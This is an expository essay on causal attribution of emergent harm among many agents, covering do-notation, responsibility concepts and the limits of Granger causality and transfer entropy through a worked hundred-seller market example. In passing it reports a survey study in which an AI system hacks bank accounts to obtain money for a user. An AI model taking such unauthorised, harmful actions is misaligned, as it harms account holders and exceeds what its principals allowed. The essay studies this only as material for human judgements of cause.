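# Attributing emergent harm to individual agents: causal methods and their limits

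## What it means to say that an agent caused a harm

Causal attribution is the task of tracing an outcome back to the actions that produced it. A good log is usually enough when there is only one actor, but often not when there are many. If several hundred trading programs sell within a second of each other and the market falls, the log shows every sale, but we still don't know which sellers to hold responsible, or whether that question even makes sense. Penalties and compensation depend on the answer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the tools that regulators use against human cartels to see which might carry over to AI agents, and identifies attribution as the primary challenge for sanctions. Without attribution, a penalty may be arbitrary or may punish a firm for behaviour it never programmed.

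### Agents, harms and a running example

An agent here is a program, a person or a firm that observes and acts on its own. A population is a set of agents acting in the same setting over the same period. Suppose someone records, step by step, what each agent does and the values of whatever the agents share, such as a price. A harm is then a condition on the recorded state that starts out false and becomes true at some time, such as a price falling below a floor or a shared reservoir running dry. This definition deliberately leaves out victims and wrongdoing, so people who disagree about fault can still agree that the harm happened, and when. However, somebody has to choose the condition. When damage builds up gradually, a different threshold can change when the harm occurs and so, possibly, which agents are found to have caused it.

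An emergent harm is one that comes from the interaction or the sum of many agents' actions, and that no single agent's rule specifies. For example, a market can crash even if no selling program was instructed to crash it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn of a stronger version, in which groups of AI agents develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no member has. The weaker sense used here includes harms that are just the sum of individual actions, and it doesn't require the group to have goals.

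Most of what follows uses one small example. A hundred agents hold the same asset and read the same news feed. When bad news arrives, fifty fast agents act one step later and fifty slow agents act two steps later. Each agent sells or holds depending on its own rule and how bad it judges the news to be, without watching the price or the other agents. If at least 60 sell within the two steps, the price falls below its floor. In this example, 80 sold and the price fell below its floor.

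Let X_i = 1 if agent i sells and X_i = 0 if it holds. The harm occurs once the sum of the X_i reaches 60, and that day it reached 80. At most 50 agents can sell at the first step, so the sum cannot reach 60 before the second.

Several notions of cause can be used to decide who caused the crash. Under Granger causality, one agent causes another's behavior if its past helps to predict the other's future. Under the but-for test, a sale caused the crash if the floor would have held without it. Theories of actual causation add degrees of responsibility, and the Shapley value, from game theory, divides the harm into shares. The sections below apply each of these to the hundred sellers.

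### Three questions that sound alike

"Did agent A cause the harm?" can stand for any of three questions:

- Does A's behaviour predict the harm?
- Would changing A's behaviour change the harm?
- Did A's act cause this particular harm?

In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, the statisticians Dawid and Musio (2021) distinguish forecasting, decision and attribution using the example of a woman called Juanita and the drug Lipitor. If Juanita has started taking the drug, judging whether she is likely to develop diabetes is forecasting. If she is still wondering whether to take it, she faces a decision, and has to compare what would happen if she took it with what would happen if she didn't. If she took it for three years and now has diabetes, working out whether the drug caused the disease is attribution. In attribution, both events are known and only the relation between them is uncertain.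 An investigator looking into the hundred sellers is in the same position, because the record contains every sale and the moment the floor broke, but the question of cause is still open.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) arranges much the same questions in a hierarchy and gives each a notation. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y given that X is *observed* to be x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone *sets* X to x. Counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened, are at the top. On Pearl's account, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or higher, however much data there is from lower levels. For instance, a shop can't tell from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled a price, since past increases may have come in different market conditions.

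### Causal graphs and the do-notation

The reason that seeing and setting come apart is easiest to grasp from a causal graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. For the sellers, put the news at the top. Draw one arrow from it down to "agent F sells", where F is some fast agent, and another down to "agent S sells", where S is a slow one. From each of those two, draw an arrow down to "the floor breaks". The result is a diamond, with no arrow across the middle between F and S. (The other 98 agents would hang in the same way between top and bottom.)

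The news is a common cause, or confounder, of the two sales. It makes them go together even though neither affects the other. Each sale is also a mediator, a variable through which one thing influences another, because the news reaches the price only through the agents who act on it. If the slow agents watched the price instead of the feed, an arrow would run from F's sale to the price and from the price to S's sale. The price would then be the mediator, and the fast agents would influence the slow ones. Fast sales come before slow sales in both cases, so the order of sales alone can't distinguish them.

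A common cause can make one thing seem to cause another when it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and, independently, a 90% chance of a migraine. On other days each chance is 10%. Someone who only observes Cheryl finds a migraine on about 65% of banana days and about 12% of the rest, so bananas seem to cause her migraines. But if someone makes her eat a banana, or stops her from eating one, her chance of a migraine is 26% either way.

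The do-notation adds a rule for getting from the first pair of numbers to the second. We compute the effect of do(X = x) by deleting every arrow that points into X, fixing X at x, and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. If somebody else decides whether Cheryl eats a banana, we can no longer infer anything about her potassium from whether she eats it. The same reasoning applies to a seller. *Observing* that agent F held its position suggests that the news was mild, and so that others probably held too. *Forcing* F to hold suggests nothing about the news, and the other 99 agents still respond to whatever the feed contained.

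Attribution goes a step further because it combines what actually happened that day with a hypothetical change to it. Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was in fact y′. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a patient. If we give her a drug and see that she does not recover, the probability that she recovered is trivially zero. But if we know only that a patient did not recover, and ask whether she would have recovered with the drug, her failure to recover is evidence that she may not have had the drug or may have a weak immune system. The answer has to account for both possibilities. For the sellers, we hold fixed the actual news and every other agent's actual rule, and ask whether the floor would have held had agent F not sold.

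Some philosophers doubt that the top two levels differ in kind. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) discusses Tim Maudlin's objection that Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals is unjustified, but it also describes a practical difference between them. Observational data and knowledge of which variables affect which are enough to calculate the probabilities that follow an intervention, provided that no common cause is missing from the data. Evaluating a counterfactual typically requires the exact equations. Dawid and Musio go further. They hold that one can study the effects of interventions without counterfactuals, but that attribution requires them. They also hold that counterfactuals introduce some arbitrariness, which extra information about the case reduces but does not in general remove. If that is right, two analysts could agree about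 the result of every possible experiment on the sellers and still disagree about who caused the crash.

### Claims about kinds and claims about one event

Philosophers distinguish type causation, a general claim such as "agents of this kind tend to cause crashes", from token or actual causation, a claim about a single event such as "this agent's sale caused this crash". Courts sometimes require proof of both. Dawid and Musio describe a suit against Pfizer in which more than three thousand women claimed that its drug Lipitor had caused their diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual women whose cases the court examined. They failed to establish the general claim for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg. The court left that claim open for 80 mg, but found that they had not established the individual claims.

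A causal claim about a particular event doesn't imply the matching general claim, nor does the general claim imply the particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a golfer whose ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees doesn't cause holes-in-one in general. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, though nobody has ever died of it. So a study of a thousand trading days might establish that fast sellers make crashes more likely without establishing whether they made the difference on any given day.

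A single event can also have several causes. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) treats each agent's action as a variable in a causal model, so that intervening on an agent means overriding what it would have done. Its example is a car with a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant that brakes when the detector signals. There is an obstacle, the assistant brakes, and the car does not crash. If either the detector or the assistant had been switched off, the car would have crashed, so both are causes of the safe outcome. The question "Which agent was *the* cause?" has no answer here, because it assumes a single cause, and that assumption is doubtful whenever a population of agents is involved.

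### Cause, authority and blame

Even a complete causal account of a harm does not settle who must answer for it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) borrow four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: having caused an event, having duties attached to a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. They hold that an AI system can be causally responsible and can have tasks, but cannot be legally or morally responsible, because it is not a legal person and, in their view, cannot choose to act otherwise.

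Authorisation is a separate question from causation. An agent's principal is the person or firm on whose authority it acts. An investigation can identify the agent without identifying the principal, or the reverse, so Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat the two failures separately in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The principal often matters more in law. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a principal is liable for its agent's conduct. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of this debate, describes the legal scholar Lior's argument that the doctrine should apply to AI agents as strict liability, and that one agent may have several principals, including its developer and its deployer.

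Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their scheme, allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without contributing causally to the harm. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. An employer may have to pay for an accident it did nothing to cause, but only because an employee caused it. Someone still has to establish that the employee's act was a cause, and establishing such a link is the difficult part when there are a hundred sellers.

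Blame depends on what the agent knew as well as what it did. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an agent's degree of blame as its degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it might have been in, for all it knew. A seller with no idea that dozens of others were about to sell may therefore bear little blame for a crash, however large its causal role.

Ordinary judgement also seems to separate causation, blame and but-for dependence, though not very tidily. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people a story in which a user asks an AI system for money and the system hacks bank accounts, and had them rate each party from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money, the AI scored about 80 as a cause and the user about 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 82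 as a cause and the AI 62, while for blame the user scored 87 and the AI 47. Yet in that version, participants' ratings of how likely the loss would have been without each party did not differ significantly, so they did not simply mean but-for dependence by "cause".

These stories involved one user and one machine in a short chain, so they offer little evidence about crowds. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI even where both had performed the same action. Courts rely on this kind of common-sense judgment when they decide causation, which is a fair reason to want definitions of cause that yield the same result for the same act, whoever performed it.

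## Granger causality: does one agent's past predict another's future?

Granger causality tests whether one agent's past helps to predict another's future. An investigator needs only a log of what each agent did over time, and doesn't have to run an experiment or know the agents' rules. That makes it a natural first method to try on a population like the hundred sellers.

### Granger's definition

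The definition comes from the economist Clive Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, who built on a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It compares two predictions of a series X. One uses all the information in the universe up to the previous moment, which Granger writes as U. The other uses all of that except the past of a series Y. Write σ²(X | U) for the variance of the errors when the prediction uses everything, and σ²(X | U − Y) for the variance when it leaves Y out. Then Y causes X if

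σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y).

If X also causes Y in the same sense, Granger calls this feedback. His method depends on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past.

Granger's 1980 essay *Testing for Causality* again starts from a general definition and narrows it until it is usable. *Granger causality*, a set of lecture notes, gives the two ideas behind the definition: a cause happens before its effect, and it holds unique information about the effect's future. The second idea matters more, because if Y still improves the prediction of X after everything else in the world has been taken into account, very little besides causation could explain the improvement.

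Nobody has data on everything else in the world. Granger called this part of the definition "completely unreal" and replaced U with a set D of recorded series. He also restricted the predictions to linear ones, and from then on used "causality" to mean "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". People usually drop the qualification, but it matters because two investigators with different logs of the same market can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of agents without either making a mistake. Granger warned that if D omits something relevant, such as a common cause of both series, the causality may be spurious.

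### The test, and a case with real influence

Suppose a log gives the net sales of a fast agent F and a slow agent S at each of 200 steps, measured from their averages. Call them f(t) and s(t). To test whether F Granger-causes S, the investigator fits two regressions. The restricted regression predicts S's sales from S's own past:

s(t) = a + b₁s(t−1) + … + bₚs(t−p) + error

The full regression adds F's past:

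s(t) = a + b₁s(t−1) + … + bₚs(t−p) + c₁f(t−1) + … + cₚf(t−p) + error

Any other recorded series that might matter goes into both. F Granger-causes S if at least one of the c's differs from zero.

The investigator has to choose p, the number of past steps to include. If S reacts three steps after F and p is 1, the test may miss the reaction. A p that is too small can also make the test show an influence that doesn't exist, because F's recent past may stand in for older values that the regression left out. A large p avoids both problems but requires more data. Information criteria, which weigh the fit of a model against its number of coefficients, are a reasonable compromise. Elvira (2026) warns in the tutorial review *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that these criteria don't remove the problem when the true process has unlimited memory.

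Adding variables to a regression never makes the fit worse, so some improvement is to be expected by chance. The F-statistic measures whether the improvement is larger than that. With RSS for the sum of squared residuals, T for the number of usable steps and k for the number of coefficients in the full regression,

F-statistic = [(RSS restricted − RSS full) / p] ÷ [RSS full / (T − k)].

The investigator compares it with the value that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. The usual measure of strength, which Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, write as a log ratio, is

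G = ln(restricted residual variance / full residual variance).

G is zero when F's past adds nothing, and it grows as F's past removes more of the error.

Now let S watch the price instead of the news feed. F's sales push the price down, and S responds one step later according to the rule

s(t) = 0.5 s(t−1) + 0.5 f(t−1) + e(t),

where f and e are independent random series with variance 1. Someone who knows F's past can predict everything except e(t), so the full residual variance is 1. Someone who knows only S's past also misses the term 0.5 f(t−1), which adds 0.25, so the restricted variance is 1.25. Hence G = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22. With 200 usable steps and residuals at their theoretical values, the sums of squares are 250 and 200 and the F-statistic is about 49, against a 5% threshold of just under 4. In the other direction, S's past doesn't help to predict F at all, so G is 0. The test gets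 both the influence and its direction right.

However, G doesn't measure how strongly S responds. If F's trades shrink to a tenth of their size while S keeps the same rule, G falls to about 0.0025, though a forced sale by F would move S as much as before. An agent that rarely varies its behaviour will therefore look unimportant even if it could have a large effect, which is a reason not to turn values of G into shares of responsibility.

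Adding a series to the record can also hide an influence. In this example S responds to the price, so once the price's past is in both regressions, F's past adds nothing to the prediction and G drops to zero, even though stopping F would still change what S did. If the investigator leaves the price out, the test shows a link from F to S. Elvira considers the causal effect in cases like this real, and only its reading as a *direct* link spurious. The indirect influence is often the one that matters for attribution, so an investigator who conditions on every recorded variable may clear an agent too easily.

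### Transfer entropy

Selling or holding is a yes-or-no matter, and a linear regression suits it poorly. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures the same kind of predictive gain without assuming a linear model. It uses Shannon's entropy H, a measure of uncertainty: the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the toss of a two-headed coin has none. With one step of memory, the transfer entropy from Y to X is

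TE = H(X(t+1) | X(t)) − H(X(t+1) | X(t), Y(t)),

or how much uncertainty about X's next value disappears when we learn Y's present value in addition to X's.

Porfiri (2018), in *Inferring Causal Relationships in Zebrafish-Robot Interactions through Transfer Entropy*, calculates transfer entropy by hand for two short series. X runs 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and Y runs 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Whenever X is 0, its next value is 1, so knowing Y doesn't improve the prediction. When X is 1, its next value is once 1 and once 0, and we can predict which from Y, which was 0 before the 1 and 1 before the 0. Y thus removes one bit of uncertainty half the time, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is half a bit. Four transitions could easily produce this pattern by chance, and Porfiri stresses that reliable estimates need long series.

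Barnett and colleagues proved that for jointly Gaussian variables, G is twice the transfer entropy in nats, the units that go with natural logarithms. For F and S, that gives a transfer entropy of about 0.11 nats, or 0.16 bits. People often prefer transfer entropy for its sensitivity to nonlinear effects, but this equivalence means it has no advantage over G in the Gaussian case. Outside that case, it can detect dependence that a linear test misses. However, Barnett and colleagues knew of no general result for how its estimates vary from sample to sample, so it is harder to tell when a value is too large to be chance.

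*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) argues that it is wrong to take the name to mean that something passes from Y to X. The paper uses two examples built on the "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

In one example, X is a series of fair coin flips, and Y's next value is the exclusive or of X's and Y's present values. The transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, which is all the uncertainty in Y's next value. But neither X's past nor Y's past helps to predict Y on its own. Only the two together do, so crediting the bit to X is arbitrary. In the other example, X and Y are both coin flips, and a third series Z takes the exclusive or of their previous values. The transfer entropy from X to Z and from Y to Z is zero, although X and Y together completely determine Z.

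The example with Z is more worrying for attribution. In the first example, flipping X really would flip Y's next value, so an investigator who reported an influence would be wrong only in calling it a "flow". But suppose that, as with Z, an agent sells when exactly one of two others has just sold. An investigator who tests agents in pairs will find that neither of the others influences it. James and colleagues show that testing one of the two while conditioning on the other's past recovers the missing bit, but the investigator would then credit each of them with the whole bit. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but object to networks in which every link joins two members, because such networks cannot represent an influence that belongs to a pair or a larger group.

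### Checking the method on a known leader

Testing whether transfer entropy gets the direction of influence right requires a case where the direction is already known. A robot can provide one because it can affect an animal while following a path the animal cannot change. In *Information Flow in Animal-Robot Interactions*, Butail, Ladu and colleagues (2014) put single zebrafish in a tank next to a painted plastic replica, which a robotic arm moved along a fixed figure-of-eight. In a control condition, another live fish took the replica's place. They ran ten trials of each condition, filmed five minutes per trial, and computed transfer entropy from the fish's and replica's positions across the width of the tank, sampled every two seconds and sorted into seven bins.

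The transfer entropy from replica to fish was significantly larger than from fish to replica (p = 0.007). Between two live fish, which could see and respond to each other, the two directions did not differ significantly (p = 0.193). When the researchers replaced the replica's path with artificial ones with the same rhythm but a random delay, the transfer entropy to the fish fell to 0.25 bits, significantly below the value for the real path.

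The method found the leader, but two results should worry anyone hoping to use it on a log. First, the transfer entropy from fish to replica was above zero, although the fish could not affect the replica's motor-driven arm. Butail and colleagues call this "misleading, but not unexpected", and suggest that in a confined space some relationship between the two movements may exist anyway. The single step of memory may have contributed. A replica in mid-tank could be heading either way, and its present position doesn't show which, but the position of a fish following it can. Data were also limited, as five minutes of sampling yields about 150 observations, while seven bins make 343 possible combinations of two present positions and a next one. Second, when they analysed one trial at many sampling intervals, the dominant direction reversed below half a second, perhaps because of correlated noise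 in the tracks.

A follow-up, *Zebrafish response to a robotic replica in three dimensions* (Ruberto, Mwaffo and colleagues, 2016), gave less clear results. It tested 50 zebrafish in five conditions. In three of these, a pre-programmed object moved beside the fish: a replica moving in three dimensions, a replica moving in two, or a transparent model. The analysis detected influence from object to fish in only one of the three. The fish may have ignored some of the objects, which wouldn't count against the method. But with at most ten fish per condition, the analysis could also have missed a real influence. One can't tell which happened from the transfer entropies alone, and an investigator with a log of unfamiliar agents would have the same problem.

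### Slow records and simultaneous moves

Elvira lists the assumptions of the linear test: the process is stable, the lag order is known, no relevant driver is missing, and the record is free of noise, aggregation and gaps. Real data often violate these assumptions. The timing of the record is a particular concern for software agents, because a program can respond in far less time than passes between entries in many logs.

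The F and S example shows how quickly an influence disappears from the record when steps are logged less often. The rule and the 200 steps are unchanged, but the log includes only every second or every third step.

| Log records | Full variance | Restricted variance | G | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every step | 1.000 | 1.250 | 0.223 | 49 |
| every 2nd step | 1.500 | 1.563 | 0.041 | 4.0 |
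| every 3rd step | 1.625 | 1.641 | 0.010 | 0.6 |

When only every second step is logged, the result barely passes the 5% threshold, and with every third step it falls far short. Slow sampling can also change which links appear. If agent A influences B one step later and B influences C one step after that, a log of every second step may show A influencing C directly, with B playing no part. Granger noted that a one-way influence can look like feedback if the sampling period is long enough. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* also lists subsampled series among the test's known deficiencies.

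Measurement noise can also make the test miss real links. Elvira simulated a chain of five processes, each influencing the next with a coefficient of 0.6, over 500 time steps. The test found every link when measurements were precise, 82% of them when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5, and 38% when it was 2. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) give conditions under which noise also creates spurious links, but they prove that the distortion is small when the noise is small relative to the signal. A log of an agent's own orders should be nearly exact, so noise matters mostly when investigators have to infer behaviour from indirect evidence, such as traffic or prices.

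The test uses only past values, so it can't detect influence between agents acting in the same step. Granger defined "instantaneous causality" for cases where the present value of Y improves the prediction of X's present value, but this improvement doesn't show which one influences the other. One can always rewrite such a model so that the same-step links form a chain, but Granger pointed out that the chain is not unique, so its order is an artefact. He suspected that apparent instantaneous causality often comes from slow recording or missing variables, and would disappear with more frequent data. For instance, if a log adds up sales over pairs of steps, half of S's first responses fall in the same entry as the sales that prompted them. Finer timestamps would help there, but not with the fifty fast sellers if they really do act at once, in which case none of them can be responding to another's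 sale.

### Agents that learn or anticipate

A single value of G for a whole log assumes the relationship between the agents stays the same throughout. Porfiri states this assumption for animals, whose interaction has to repeat over and over without changing in strength or direction. Learning agents are likely to violate it. Suppose S follows F for the first 100 steps, then discovers that this loses money and does the opposite for the next 100, so the coefficient on F's sales goes from 0.5 to −0.5. Over the whole log the two halves cancel and G is zero, even though each half tested separately gives 0.22 again.

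Granger saw that causality could change over time and could be defined for a particular moment, but he did not pursue this because it led away from testable definitions. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) reviews the measures that later statisticians devised. Short time windows track a changing relationship more closely but contain fewer observations, and an agent that updates its rule every few steps may never behave consistently for long enough to give a usable sample.

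Anticipation is a more serious problem, because more data of the same kind won't fix it. The test uses the order of events in time to infer which caused which, but an agent that forecasts another's action can respond before it happens. Suppose a large fund sells amounts x(t) that vary at random with variance 1, and a trading program guesses each sale one step early, with an error of variance 1, and sells ahead of it. The variance of the error in predicting the fund's sales is 1 without the program's past and 0.5 with it, so G = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, three times the value for F's real influence on S. G from the fund to the program is 0. The test therefore identifies the program as the leader and the fund as the follower, even though stopping the program would not change the fund's sales.

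Granger discussed the extreme case, in which Y is X shifted one step earlier, and others where a series follows an exact formula. He conceded that his definition could seem contrary to common sense in these cases, but found it hard to think of a testable alternative. The best remedy is to include more data. If the fund's orders were recorded before the program acted on them, adding those orders to both regressions would mean that the program's past no longer improved the prediction. If the program inferred the fund's intentions from its own analysis, such a record may not exist.

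### A hundred series at once

Models with many agents are hard to fit because they have so many coefficients. If each of n agents may respond to the past p steps of every agent, the model has p·n² coefficients. For 100 sellers and five lags, that is 50,000, or 500 in each agent's equation, so fitting the model by ordinary regression requires a log of more than 500 steps.

Testing agents in pairs avoids this, and software makes it easy. *grangersearch* (2026), a package for the statistics language R, runs the test on every pair in a dataset without conditioning on the other series, and has no built-in correction for the number of tests. A hundred agents make 9,900 ordered pairs, so around 495 results would be significant at the 5% level even if no agent influenced any other. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests. F's influence on S would still be significant after this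 correction with its F-statistic of 49, but not with the 4.0 obtained when the log recorded only every second step.

Elvira reviews some better options. The lasso fits all the coefficients together and penalizes their size, which pushes most of them to zero. The PCMCI algorithm first narrows the candidate influences on each series, then tests those that remain. Investigators can also rule links out in advance, as heart researchers did when they excluded direct connections between distant electrodes. For AI agents, they could do this with a record of what each agent could see, since an agent can't respond to messages or prices that never reached it. All of these methods still depend on the other premises. In one of Elvira's simulations, the true system had 9 links over time, counting each process's effect on itself. With measurement noise, ordinary regression produced 50 apparent coefficients,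 and the lasso still kept 25 of them, despite 200,000 observations.

Similar agents raise a further problem. Suppose two fast agents run the same program, always sell the same amounts, and both influence S. Dropping either agent's past from the full regression makes the prediction no worse, because the other's past supplies the same information. Neither agent Granger-causes S, though the two together do. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) treats the milder case, in which series that are correlated but not identical lower the measured influence. A block test, which drops a whole group's past at once, would detect the pair. But the investigator has to know which agents to group, and the result applies to the group, not to either member.

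### From a series to a single crash

Even if all these premises hold and F does Granger-cause S, the result is still only about prediction. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a primer on finding causes in time series, says that predictive causality implies a system's causal structure under certain conditions, but isn't enough to establish it without additional assumptions. Barnett and colleagues say more bluntly that only perturbing a system and watching what follows can identify its physical causes unambiguously.

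Even a result that did reveal the causal structure would describe how F and S usually behave, whereas the investigator has to explain a single crash. *Local Granger Causality* (2020) comes closest to providing a measure for single events. It shows that the usual measure is an average of values at each moment, and computes those values exactly for Gaussian processes. An investigator could look up the value at the moment of the crash. But a high value would mean that F's past was especially informative about S at that moment, which could be true even if F were only anticipating S.

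To apply the regression to the crash, we have to assume that its equation describes how S decides how much to sell. Say F's sales were 4 units above average on the day of the crash, and S's were 5 units above average one step later. With a coefficient of 0.5, S would have sold 2 units fewer had F sold only its average amount. The F-statistic doesn't support this counterfactual about a single day unless the coefficient matches S's actual rule. The counterfactual also covers only how much S sold. Whether the floor would have held with 2 fewer units on the market depends on what everyone else was selling.

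## When many agents act on the same signal

In the last section, S responded to F's sales, so the test correctly detected an influence. In the running example, the hundred sellers all read one news feed and ignore both the price and each other, so none of them influences another. But the fifty fast agents act on the news one step before the fifty slow ones, so their sales predict very well what the slow agents will do next.

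### The hundred sellers, worked through

Let Z(t) be how bad the news is at step t, measured from its average. It has variance 1, and each step's news is independent of the last. A fast agent F and a slow agent S sell

f(t) = Z(t−1) + e(t)

s(t) = Z(t−2) + u(t)

where e and u are the agents' own errors in judging the news. Every agent's errors have variance 0.25 and are independent of everyone else's. Sales are again measured from each agent's average.

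Suppose an investigator has the log of sales but not the feed. S's sales have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. S's own past doesn't help to predict them, because its earlier sales were responses to earlier news, so the restricted residual variance is 1.25 as well. F's last sale, f(t−1), is Z(t−2) plus an error. In other words, it is a noisy reading of exactly the news that S is about to act on. The best linear guess at that news is 0.8 times F's sale, which leaves 0.2 of the news's variance unexplained. Adding S's own error gives a full residual variance of 0.45, so

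G = ln(1.25 / 0.45) ≈ 1.02.

The real influence in the last section produced a G of 0.22, less than a quarter of the value here. Transfer entropy does no better, since it is half of G for Gaussian variables. Here it is 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits.

G is zero for the other kinds of pair. A slow agent's past reflects news that the fast agents have already acted on, so it can't help to predict them. Two fast agents respond to the same item in the same step, so neither's past helps to predict the other's next sale. The same is true of two slow agents. So 50 × 50 = 2,500 of the 9,900 ordered pairs have a positive G. These links all run from a fast agent to a slow one, and all are false. Drawn as a network, they make it look as if fifty leaders each steer the same fifty followers, and a regulator who believed this would hold the fast sellers responsible for the slow sellers' part in the crash.

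That confuses observing F's sales with forcing them, a distinction do-notation makes explicit. If we observe F selling 2 units more than usual, we should expect S to sell 1.6 units more than usual at the next step, but if somebody forces F to sell 2 extra units, we should expect nothing unusual from S.

Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, simulated pairs of series with a hidden common input and found the same pattern. The ordinary test reported a link between the two series when the input reached one later than the other, but worked correctly when it reached both at once. So the 2,500 false links come entirely from a difference in reaction time, which might exist only because some programs check the feed more often.

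Two-way links between agents are a fair reason to suspect a shared signal, but finding only one-way links does not rule one out. *Causality Networks* (2014) considers two-way links the more likely result of a shared signal in physical systems, and *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) treats them as a possible sign of an unobserved common cause. The sellers' links are one-way, but only because their news is independent from step to step. If each step's news had a correlation of 0.9 with the last, regressions with one step of memory would give a G of 0.42 from fast to slow, 0.08 from slow to fast and 0.13 between two agents of the same speed, so all 9,900 pairs would have a positive G.

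### Longer logs and stricter tests

With 200 usable steps and residuals at their theoretical values, the sums of squares for F and S are 250 and 90, and the F-statistic is about 350. The 5% threshold is just under 4. Dividing 5% by the 9,900 tests raises the threshold to about 22, which doesn't change the result. With 2,000 steps the F-statistic is about 3,550.

A significance level limits how often the test reports a predictive relation where none exists, but here one does exist. The coefficient on F's past is 0.8, and more data only makes the estimate more precise. Of the 7,400 pairs with no predictive relation, about 370 would pass at the 5% level by chance, and the correction removes nearly all of those. It leaves all 2,500 links from fast to slow in place, because the error there is in inferring influence from prediction, and no significance level applies to that inference.

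Arai's hidden input was much weaker than the sellers' news, with a correlation of only 0.4 between the errors of the two series. The ordinary test still produced the false link with high probability at 75 observations, and "inevitably" once the sample was large. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) found that comparing the series with time-reversed copies, which some researchers do to weed out false links, cannot rule out a hidden common cause either.

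### Putting the signal into the regression

If the problem is that the investigator left out the news, the natural response is to include it. The table shows the effect on the link from F to S.

| Also in both regressions | Restricted variance | Full variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.250 | 0.450 | 1.02 |
| the news, recorded exactly | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| the news, recorded with noise of variance 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.361 | 0.22 |
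| the other 49 fast agents | 0.2551 | 0.2550 | 0.0004 |

Controlling for an exact record of the news removes the false link completely, but only if the regression includes news from far enough back. S acts on news that is two steps old, so the latest item is irrelevant to its next sale. If an investigator adds only that item, G stays at 1.02.

Exact records are also hard to get. Z is the badness of the news as the agents understood it, but the log might hold only headlines, or a sentiment score computed from them. If that record has noise of variance 0.25, it is exactly as good a reading of the news as F's sale is. Two independent readings are better than one, so F's sale still improves the prediction, and G comes out at 0.22. That is almost the same value as for the real influence in the last section, so G alone can't distinguish the two cases. A better record reduces G but doesn't bring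 it to zero. With noise of variance 0.01, G is about 0.0015, which a test would probably miss in a 200-step log but find significant in a log of 10,000 steps, so a longer log makes this false positive more likely. *The Sensitivity of Trivariate Granger Causality to Test Criteria and Data Errors* (2019) discusses both false links and missed ones in tests that condition on a third series.

An investigator without a record of the feed could include all the other agents instead. Together, the past sales of 49 fast agents reveal the news almost perfectly, so F's own past adds almost nothing. Its G falls to 0.0004, and a value that small would typically reach the 5% threshold only with a log of about 10,000 steps. The same is true of each of the fifty fast agents. But if the investigator drops all fifty at once, the residual variance rises from 0.255 to 1.25, and G for the block is 1.59, the largest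 value in the example.

As variables are added to the regression, the test goes from flagging every agent to flagging none on the same log, while the fast agents as a group look even more influential. The last section described two identical programs that did influence S, where the test missed each program but a block test would have caught the pair. The fifty fast agents produce the same pattern without any influence. A block test can therefore show that a group's past is informative, but not that the group affected anyone.

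### When the agents move the signal themselves

So far the signal has come from outside. Many agents also share a market price as a signal, but they move it themselves. As the last section showed, including such a price in both regressions hides a real influence that passes through it. The investigator may not be able to tell from the regressions whether the signal comes from outside or is moved by the agents.

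Suppose that the slow agents stop reading the feed and watch the price. F's sales vary as before, with variance 1.25, but now they push the price down. Let the fall in the price be

m(t) = 0.8 f(t) + n(t),

where n is other traders' activity with variance 0.2, and let S sell s(t) = m(t−1) + u(t). Without the price in the regressions, the residual variances are 1.25 and 0.45, and G is 1.02. With the price in both, the variances are 0.25 and 0.25, and G is 0. These are exactly the figures for the news feed. But if somebody forces F to sell one extra unit, S now sells 0.8 units more, whereas under the feed S's sales wouldn't change. Conditioning on the signal gives the right answer about influence in one market and the wrong answer in the other.

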